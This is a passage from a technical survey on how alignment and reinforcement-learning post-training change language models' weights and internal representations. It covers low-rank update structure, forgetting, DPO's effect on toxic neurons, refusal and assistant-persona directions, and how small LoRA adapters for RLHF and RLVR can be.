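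The experiment therefore shows that strengthening one direction is enough to reproduce the reasoning performance, but not that this direction produced the performance in the trained model, where the direction was much weaker. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that the rank-1 piece would be too small to have an effect without rescaling.

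Several pieces of the weight change probably contribute to the same change in behaviour. When Cai and colleagues tested large pieces separately, the largest improved reasoning the most, but some of the others also improved it substantially. One strengthened piece may be able to produce the effect that many weaker pieces produce together in the trained model.

Rescaling also complicates the comparison with SFT. On a maths test, the rank-1 version of an SFT model reached only 2.5% of the full model's accuracy, while the rank-1 DAPO model reached 100%. Cai and colleagues conclude that SFT depends on many more directions. But the average update was about a thousand times larger for SFT (10.75) than for DAPO (0.01), although their text describes the difference as ten- to a hundredfold. The rank-1 SFT model could have scored poorly because rescaling put such a large update into one direction and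 damaged the model.

Shen and colleagues provide better evidence that the two kinds of update have different shapes. They measured stable rank, which is an update's total squared size divided by the squared size of its largest piece. Stable rank would be about 1 for the first example above and about 27 for an update whose largest piece has 19.3% of its total size. During training, the update's stable rank rose with SFT and fell with RLVR. This measure doesn't depend on the update's overall size and involves no rescaling.

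### What is lost by keeping one direction

Ye and colleagues tested what happens to other abilities when a model keeps only the rescaled rank-1 piece. The table gives scores in per cent for the full model and then for its rank-1 version:

| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | Safety questions (SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
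| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |

Fifteen of the sixteen scores fell, mostly by three to seven points. A fifth model, which had also gone through SFT, improved on three of the four tests, and its safety score rose from 45.2 to 66.1. Ye and colleagues suggest that keeping only one direction removed some of the damage from SFT.

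For the RLVR models, the paper concludes that the other directions preserve knowledge, safety and the ability to follow instructions. Strengthening one direction about fivefold may also do harm. The rank-1 version of Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored lower on three of the four tests than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no RLVR update of this kind. If the rank-1 version lacked only the benefits of the discarded directions, we might expect it to score about as well as the model before RLVR. Rescaling a different direction to the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

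Ye and colleagues also removed the other directions during training, by replacing the accumulated update with its rank-1 piece every ten steps. The training reward was clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on new maths problems was only slightly lower. They think the other directions partly fit the training problems in a way that doesn't generalise. Safety scores fell in these runs too, so they don't recommend training models this way.

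### Why training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs rewarded correct answers and had no explicit KL penalty. They repeated the training with many settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks.

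At the same level of performance on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten less. A model for controlling a robot arm showed the same pattern. For both training methods, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. Measures of how much the weights had changed were worse predictors.

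Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose the original model answers a prompt incorrectly with probability 0.70 and gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.25 and 0.05. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, at 0.83 and 0.17. Its KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.30, or 1.2. If an SFT dataset contains only the less likely correct answer, training moves the model towards a policy that always gives that answer, whose divergence is −ln 0.05, or 3.0.

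The image experiment tested this explanation. A small network labeled images of digits, and any label that matched the digit in being even or odd counted as correct. SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. The reduction in forgetting therefore comes from the answers a model trains on, whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

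The researchers also compared language models, varying whether training used the model's own samples and whether it included wrong answers. Models trained on their own samples forgot less, whether or not wrong answers were included. This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers visibly changes few weights.

These results are about why models forget during fairly short training runs on narrow tasks with clear right answers. A long enough run could still move a policy far from its starting point, especially without a KL penalty.

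### What is known about preference training

Most of the evidence on preference training comes from DPO and similar methods. Mukherjee and colleagues found that these methods visibly change few weights, and that the updates have almost full rank. Zhu and colleagues examined one DPO model and one SimPO model, both trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and again found little rotation and few visible changes to principal weights. They label these results RLHF, but neither model was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

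The rank-1 result looks weaker for DPO. Cai and colleagues' DPO model, trained on pairs of maths solutions, reached 62% of its full accuracy with one direction per matrix and 88% with half the directions. The pairs concerned correct reasoning, so even this result doesn't test general human preferences.

None of these studies analysed the weights of a model trained as InstructGPT was, with PPO and a reward model learned from human comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues' PPO model was trained with automatic scores for maths steps, and Cai and colleagues' PPO model was also trained on reasoning problems. We therefore don't know how many weights classical RLHF changes, whether the changes avoid the principal directions, or whether one direction could reproduce them.

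Classical RLHF trains on the model's own answers, which is a reason to expect small updates and little forgetting, but this doesn't always prevent substantial forgetting. In InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.), reinforcement learning without added pretraining text lowered some benchmark scores much more than SFT had. This isn't a direct comparison of the two methods, because the reinforcement learning came after SFT and had a different goal.

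## What does alignment training change in the model's internal representations?

Small changes to a model's weights can add up to a large change in its activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. Researchers have compared activations before and after alignment training (post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless) and found that much of what this training relies on already exists in the base model. Training seems mainly to change how strongly the model uses it. Most of the evidence comes from DPO, or from finished chat models that went through several kinds of training, so it rarely separates the effect of RLHF from that of other methods.

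### Finding and testing a direction

Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in this vector's space. To find such a direction, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

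Suppose activations have only three components. Two true statements produce (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2), whose average is (3, 1, 1). Two false ones produce (1, 2, 2) and (1, 4, 0), whose average is (1, 3, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives t = (2, −2, 0). The third component varies between statements, but it is 0 in t because its average is the same for both groups.

A probe tests whether the direction also separates true from false in new statements. It takes the dot product of t with a new activation and converts it into a probability that the statement is true. For (2, 1, 5), the dot product is 2, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it.

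Activation steering tests whether the model uses the direction t by adding a multiple of t to the activations while the model runs. Adding t to the false statement's activation, (1, 2, 2), gives (3, 0, 2) and raises its dot product with t from −2 to 6. If the model then calls the statement true, the direction affects its output.

A direction can pass both tests and still mix several properties. If all the true statements were shorter than the false ones, t would partly encode length. Researchers therefore often test a direction on topics they didn't use to find it.

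### How DPO reduces toxic text

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, each with a key vector k and a value vector v. For each neuron, the layer computes k·x for its input x, applies a nonlinear function, and adds v, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. So k determines when a neuron is active and v determines what it adds.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that produce toxic text in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled comments, then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these promoted swear words or insults.

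They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one with its activations pushed towards toxicity. No humans compared the continuations.

DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99, as it was for the model's other weights. The model activated these vectors less strongly because the residual stream had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the toxic neurons' keys. For example, if a key is (1, 1) and the input is (2, 1), the dot product is 3. Adding an offset of (−1.5, −1) to the input reduces the dot product to 0.5, so the neuron adds much less of its value vector, even though its key and value vectors are the same.

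The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them nearly inactive on the toxic prompts. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

Avoiding the toxic neurons turns out to be a small part of the explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on four models. They then took each original model and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. The table compares the resulting toxicity scores with those from other interventions:

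| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four larger groups changed | Toxicity direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of them contributed less to the toxicity direction after DPO, while the others contributed more. The net effect was a reduction in toxicity.

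Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and almost as much in the other two. It could exceed DPO's effect because it left out the neurons whose changes increased toxicity.

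Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. A single direction can therefore reproduce much of DPO's effect, even though no small set of neurons is responsible for it.

### Truthfulness, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it: an SFT model and the fully post-trained Instruct version. Tests on models from other families gave similar results.

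The direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar in all three Llama models. When the researchers used the base model's direction to probe the Instruct model's activations, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the Instruct model's own direction on all six topics, and higher on three. The base model's direction was also about as effective for steering the Instruct model's judgements of truth.

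Refusal changed more. The researchers compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a refusal direction, and the base model's direction was very different from those of the SFT and Instruct models. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test. Adding the SFT model's direction to the Instruct model made it refuse 98% of them, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. When added to the SFT model, the base model's direction produced refusals 85% of the time.

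One explanation is that the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its refusal direction may encode the topic of a request more than the act of refusing. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that a post-trained model's refusal direction works in its base model. So post-training may have linked harmful requests to a kind of response the base model could already produce.

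Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain without changing which token ranks first. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the comparison did not explain changes in confidence. But it would miss a change in how strongly the model activates those neurons, which is how DPO changed the toxic neurons.

### The assistant axis

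Alignment training also gives a chat model a default character, usually a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Researchers had three models each play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role. The main direction of variation between roles ran from fantastical characters to ones like a reviewer or consultant, and was very similar in all three models. The default assistant was close to one end. They defined the assistant axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the other roles.

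Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to claim to have a human name or a past, and strong steering often produced mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant made them less likely to comply with prompts that told them to play a harmful character. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activations from falling below a typical value on the axis cut harmful responses to such prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

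Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues fed the Instruct model's answers to the Gemma base model and found that the main direction of variation between roles had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the same direction in the Instruct model. This shows that the base model distinguishes the roles similarly when it reads these answers, but not that it would play them the same way.

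Lu and colleagues took the axis from the Instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models to steer them as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The steered completions described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. They think post-training builds on these helpful human characters and adds further associations, such as being an AI.

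Some directions for character traits form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour developed much later than evil. Early directions could still steer the finished Instruct model, even though their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero.

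Of Olmo 3's later training stages, DPO seems to have had the most effect. Steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective mainly after DPO, while SFT weakened only the impolite direction and RLVR added little. The DPO pairs came mostly from stronger and weaker models, so this doesn't directly show the effect of human preferences.

### A rank-1 adapter as a steering vector

LoRA can make this kind of change directly. A rank-1 adapter has one row, a, in A and one column, b, in B. Leaving out the scaling constant, it adds

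b(a·x)

to the layer's output. The vector b is the same for every input, and only its strength, a·x, varies. Activation steering also adds a fixed vector, but the researcher chooses the strength. A rank-1 adapter therefore resembles activation steering with a learned switch.

Suppose b is the truthfulness direction from earlier, (2, −2, 0), and a is (0, 0, 1). For the input (1, 4, 0), the adapter adds nothing. For (1, 2, 2), it adds (4, −4, 0). If the third component were −1, it would add (−2, 2, 0), which points in the opposite direction. The adapter therefore scales b by the input's third component, which can be negative, rather than just switching b on or off.

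An adapter of rank r contains r pairs, each made up of a row of A and a column of B. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the rows of A as detecting concepts and the columns of B as steering directions. The variant in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the k largest, so the other pairs have no effect on the output.

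A LoRA adapter most closely resembles a steering vector when it modifies a matrix that writes directly to the residual stream. An adapter on the query matrix instead changes which positions the attention module attends to. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that steering vectors usually act on the residual stream itself, while LoRA acts on the input to one component.

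Adapters may use very few of the directions available to them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that adapters added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The vectors almost always pointed along the same line, in one direction or its opposite.

A rank-1 adapter is unusually easy to inspect because it produces only one number, a·x, per token for each matrix it adapts. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), rank-1 adapters on every matrix in each layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recovered most of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning. The resulting 448 numbers per token were about as interpretable as individual MLP neurons.

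There is also a mathematical reason to expect preference training to resemble steering. Let h be the final hidden state, and let e₊ and e₋ be the output vectors that give the logits of a preferred and a rejected next token. Then

ln π(preferred) − ln π(rejected) = h·(e₊ − e₋)

Moving h along e₊ − e₋ widens this gap fastest, whatever the prompt. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) shows that one gradient step on a simple preference loss is equivalent to steering if the step changes the activations directly.

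*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as adding a fixed direction to the hidden state. This is a local approximation, because real training changes the weights over many steps and uses whole answers. Lee and colleagues found a consistent shift in GPT-2, which suggests that the approximation is sometimes reasonable.

### Does alignment training reuse old features or create new ones?

The best evidence that post-training reuses the base model's representations is that the base model's truthfulness direction also steers the post-trained model. It wouldn't if post-training had erased that representation. The unchanged toxic value vectors also show that a behaviour can become rare while the weights that support it remain.

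But post-training also seems to add representations. Du and colleagues had models judge a false statement, then replaced part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a true statement. The replacements changed the answer in nearly the same places in base and post-trained models. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

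Researchers have also searched for new features with crosscoders, which break down the activations of two models into a shared list of features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that earlier crosscoder studies found features introduced by SFT. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the standard method can make a feature look absent from the base model when it is only weaker there. Most of the apparently new features it examined had this kind of problem, so earlier studies may have overstated how many features training creates.

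Theory doesn't settle whether post-training can create new features or only strengthen existing ones. In the simplified model from *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a feature that is completely absent before post-training can never appear. A LoRA adapter with both A and B at zero could not train, for a similar reason. But a feature in a real network may be very weak rather than completely absent, and training could then strengthen it.

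Single-direction methods also tend to make behaviour look simpler than it is. Subtracting two averages always gives a single direction, even if the behaviour depends on several or on a nonlinear combination. Steering shows what a direction can do when a researcher strengthens it, which may be more than it does in normal use. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) calls for more controlled uses of steering and urges caution about associating high-level behaviours with a direction.

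Comparisons between models can mislead. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) warns that a chat model may look different partly because researchers gave it plain text without the formatting it was trained on.

It's also uncertain how far these findings apply to the most capable models. The alignment training studies above used open models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. The main role direction was similar across three model families, which is a reason to expect something like it in larger models. But Lu and colleagues didn't test frontier models or models with reasoning training, and long reinforcement learning runs might create more new features than the training studied here.

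For commercial models, most of the available evidence is about behaviour. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts the result of a user's coin flip, which decides whether the next task is harmful. The base model treated the coin as fair, but the post-trained model gave more probability to the outcome that led to the harmless task. If post-training had only selected a character for the assistant's own turns, the model's predictions about the user should have stayed the same. Post-training therefore changed more than how the assistant speaks, but the test can't show whether the change relies on features the base model already had or on new ones.

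## Can RLHF be done with LoRA, and how small can the adapter be?

RLHF can be done with LoRA, and in published tests the results are usually close to those of full fine-tuning. LoRA can also save more memory in RLHF than in SFT, because several of the networks RLHF needs can share one frozen base. Adapters can be extremely small in RLVR on maths, but it's less clear that such small adapters are enough to learn human preferences.

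### One frozen base in several roles

PPO's four networks (the policy, value network, reference model and reward model) take 252 GB before activations if each has 7 billion parameters.

With LoRA, the policy and the value network each become a frozen 14 GB copy plus an adapter. The two adapters have 14 million parameters each and, at 16 bytes per parameter, take about 0.45 GB together. The total falls to 56.4 GB, nearly all of it frozen weights.

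Some of these frozen copies are identical. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model and LoRA leaves those weights unchanged, so the two models differ only by the adapter. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) therefore stores the shared weights once. The program computes Wx + BAx for the policy, and switches the adapter off and computes Wx for the reference probabilities in the KL penalty. The value network and the reward model can share weights in the same way if the value network starts as a copy of the reward model.

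To use a single base model, Santacroce and colleagues trained one model with two output layers, one for logits and one for reward scores. The loss was the next-token loss on the preferred answer plus 0.1 times the reward model's loss on the pair. During reinforcement learning, the model without an adapter provides both the reference probabilities and the rewards. One adapter turns it into the policy, and another turns it into the value network.

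| Setup | Copies of the weights | Standard count, 7 billion parameters | Santacroce and colleagues, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4 | 252 GB | 111.8 GB (estimate) |
| LoRA, separate copies | 4 | 56.4 GB | 53.2 GB |
| LoRA, adapters switched off for frozen roles | 2 | 28.4 GB | – |
| LoRA, one shared base | 1 | 14.4 GB | 15.9 GB |

The figures for full fine-tuning differ because Santacroce and colleagues split the optimiser's data across eight GPUs. By the standard count, that arrangement needs about 105 GB per GPU. They couldn't fit full fine-tuning on their hardware, so they estimated its memory use by scaling up a measurement from a smaller model.

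Sharing the base model freed enough memory for each GPU to process four answers at once instead of one, and the time per answer fell from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

A developer could also train the reward model as a third adapter on the same base, which would avoid the joint training. Once frozen, that adapter would add only 0.03 GB.

For DPO, or for GRPO with an automatic checker and a KL penalty, LoRA reduces the total from 126 GB to about 14.2 GB, because the policy and the reference model can share one base.

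### Early tests with preference rewards

The main comparisons using learned reward models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their models are now several generations old. Language models judged the final results in every comparison.

Santacroce and colleagues trained Llama 7B on four datasets, some with human preferences and one with GPT-4's rankings, and had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with the others'. PPO with separate LoRA copies had an average win rate of 50.7%, versus 48.6% for SFT. PPO with a shared base did better, at 55.5%, but it did worse than separate copies on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Using a single adapter for both the policy and the value network lowered the win rate to 46.5%, which supports Stiennon and colleagues' choice to keep the two networks' weights separate.

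These results don't show whether LoRA reduces quality, because there was no fully fine-tuned PPO model to compare against. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) includes that comparison. It builds on AlpacaFarm, a public LLaMA 7B project that had released its SFT model, a reward model trained on human preferences, and a policy trained with full PPO. Sun et al. repeated only the PPO stage, using rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices, which took two GPUs instead of eight.

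The LoRA policy beat an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, 47.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the full PPO policy and 37.0% for SFT. LoRA trained for 2.5 times as many steps as the released policy, so this is evidence that LoRA can reach the same quality, but not that it learns as fast. Lowering the scaling factor α from 64 to 1 reduced the win rate by about six points.

Sun and colleagues also checked the facts in biographies that the models wrote. The SFT model's claims were correct 39.7% of the time, the LoRA policy's 39.4% and the full PPO policy's 34.5%. The full PPO policy wrote longer biographies, with 37 claims each compared with 27, which could explain some of the gap. However, a LoRA policy trained without a KL penalty made 34 claims per biography and still got 38.4% of them right.

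Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the broadest comparison, using Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro models. They trained both reward models and policies with LoRA. Reward models with adapters predicted the labels about as accurately as those with all their weights trained. The table shows how PaLM 2 S, the largest text model they trained, did after reinforcement learning. Depending on the task, the score is the percentage of answers judged harmless, answers preferred to a baseline answer, or phone-control actions judged correct.

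| Task | SFT | Full RLHF | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 75.5 | 96.6 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| Helpful answers | 50.0 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 61.3 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| Summaries of messages | 50.0 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 75.5 |
| Controlling a phone | 77.7 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 86.4 |

At rank 16, LoRA was within two points of full RLHF or ahead of it on every task. The paper reports in its text that policies improve with rank, but in a table caption it reports no significant variation. Rank seems to matter on some tasks, since rank 1 was enough for harmlessness but did no better than SFT on phone control. The phone-control rewards came from a model trained on human demonstrations, not on comparisons.

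LoRA did much worse on the smallest model, scoring 31.7% on Reddit summaries compared with 48.4% for full RLHF. The paper calls this gap marginal. The adapters covered only the attention matrices, which Thinking Machines later found to be a weak choice, so adapting every matrix might have narrowed the gap.

LoRA also saved less memory and time than you might expect from how few weights it trains. In reinforcement learning, it reduced peak memory by 20% to 27% and ran 5% to 30% faster. Activations take up memory whichever weights are trained, and much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers. Training the reward model involves no generation, and LoRA made it 15% to 90% faster.

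### Rank 1 on maths problems

More recent tests mostly use verifiable rewards. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) states that LoRA is now widely used for reinforcement learning. Tina, an early example from 2025, used LoRA to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

To test how low the rank could be, Thinking Machines trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on two sets of maths problems, rewarding correct final answers, and searched for the best learning rate at each rank. Rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

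It used Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves maths performance, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment then used harder problems and the Qwen3-8B base model. LoRA models of different ranks and fully fine-tuned models improved at almost the same pace and scored similarly on competition problems that weren't in the training data. Models trained either way learned to write longer solutions, check their work and go back when an approach failed.

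This is stronger evidence for small adapters than Cai and colleagues' finding that a rank-1 piece of a finished update can reproduce most of the update's effect, because here the restriction applied throughout training and the result was not rescaled.

### How many bits a reward provides

Thinking Machines expected this result because a reward contains little information. In SFT, the model learns from every token of an example answer, whereas in RLVR it writes the answer itself and learns only whether that answer was right, which is at most one bit.

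The argument can be made precise. For one answer, the policy gradient is

G = S · A

where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and A is the advantage. The policy produces the answer before any reward arrives, so S contains no new information about which answers the checker accepts. All of that information has to come through A, a single number. An answer therefore can't provide more information about the reward than A contains, however long it is and however many weights the model has.

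In the maths experiment, the policy answered about 10,000 problems 32 times each, which gives 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At the usual estimate of 2 bits per parameter, it can store over 5 million bits, far more than it needs.

Each answer's result usually provides less than one bit of information, because a predictable result is less informative. It provides one bit if the policy succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate, and 0.08 bits at 1%.

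Thinking Machines also applied the estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose RLVR run used about 5.3 million answers, and predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result. Reproducing it would be a much more demanding test.

The argument has two important gaps. First, it limits what training can learn about the reward, but an adapter with enough storage might still be unable to produce the required change in behaviour, or training might fail to find that change. Second, each update also contains S, which depends on the particular words the policy wrote and so adds noise to the adapter. This noise should partly cancel over many samples, because only features that affect the reward are consistently reinforced.

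The one-bit figure also applies only to methods that give a single reward for the whole answer. An algorithm that scores every step, or trains the model to predict its environment, could learn much more from each attempt.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the idea much further. Even at rank 1, LoRA needs a full row and column for every matrix it adapts. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes these directions from the pretrained weights:

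W_new = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V are the leading part of the SVD of W, usually the top two directions, and each P is a small fixed random matrix. Training changes only v₁ to v_u. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model may have only a handful of trainable parameters.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems with GRPO and with SFT, searching for the best learning rate at each size:

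| Trained parameters | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

They estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Their explanation is that SFT has to store every detail of the example answers, relevant or not. SFT may also have needed larger updates because it used solutions the model hadn't written. SFT on the model's own correct solutions would be a fairer comparison, and Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that it would need smaller changes.

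It's unclear how much training the 13 parameters improved the model. The paper's text gives the model's original accuracy as 76%, which implies a gain of 15 points. But a table in the same paper lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 88.2% for this one, which would make the gain only about three points.

Training on difficult maths problems raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of its gain. But Morris and colleagues took the baseline and full fine-tuning scores from another study, so differences in setup could affect the comparison.

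Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain only 208 bits, far too few to store many new facts or methods. The school maths run generated 90,000 answers, so the final update could hold only a tiny fraction of the information available. The training must therefore mostly have made the model use abilities it already had, perhaps by writing longer solutions, as Morris and colleagues suggest. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that RLVR mostly makes a base model's existing solutions more reliable.

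How small the adapter can be depends heavily on the base model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many adapter parameters as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed smaller adapters. These experiments were all on maths, and a task that requires new knowledge would presumably need a larger adapter.

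### Reward models and DPO

A reward model's score can take many values, so it can provide more than one bit per answer. If 256 levels of the score were meaningfully different, each answer could provide up to 8 bits. At that rate, 320,000 answers could provide up to about 2.6 million bits, which is still within a rank-1 adapter's estimated capacity.

The human judgements behind the score contain less information than that. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking contains at most 18.5 bits and all the rankings together contain at most about 610,000 bits. But the policy can also learn the reward model's errors and whatever the reward model retained from pretraining, so the first estimate is safer.

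Storage is therefore unlikely to limit small adapters in classical RLHF. But enough storage doesn't guarantee good results. In Sidahmed and colleagues' phone-control result, rank 1 gave no improvement over SFT.

For DPO, the adapter size needed depends on which model wrote the answers in each pair. If the reference model wrote both, only the label contains information about people's preferences, at most one bit per pair. But if a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, as in Olmo 3, the policy can also learn from the text itself, which can make DPO closer to SFT than to reinforcement learning. At one bit per token, a 500-token answer could provide up to 500 bits. Storing all of that for 150,000 pairs would take an adapter of about rank 14 on Llama-3.1-8B.

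### Why PiSSA collapses under RLVR

Variants of LoRA perform almost equally well in SFT once each has a suitable learning rate, but they can behave very differently in RLVR. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, compared five ways of initialising A and B at rank 16. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with DAPO, the GRPO variant without a KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with the standard deviation between runs:

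| Method | Starting point | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | A random, B zero | 62.4 ± 3.0 |
| PiSSA | A and B from the largest singular directions, scaled by singular values | 4.6 ± 3.3 |
| MiLoRA | A and B from the smallest singular directions, scaled by singular values | 51.7 ± 1.0 |
| LoRA-RLPO | A from the largest singular directions, unscaled, B zero | 65.0 ± 0.6 |
| LoRA-RLMO | A from the smallest singular directions, unscaled, B zero | 63.8 ± 1.6 |

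Part of PiSSA's problem is that it scales A and B by the square roots of the singular values. For a direction with a singular value of 9, it puts a factor of 3 into each matrix. The gradient for B includes A's factor of 3, and the change in B is multiplied by A again to produce the output. A plain gradient step on B therefore has 9 times the effect it would have without the scaling, and the same is true of a step on A. When Zhang and colleagues used the same directions without the scaling, the policy changed more slowly, and it collapsed later and less severely.

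PiSSA may therefore need a lower learning rate than plain LoRA, as it did in one SFT test. Starting with a lower rate might prevent its collapse, although reducing the rate during training didn't.

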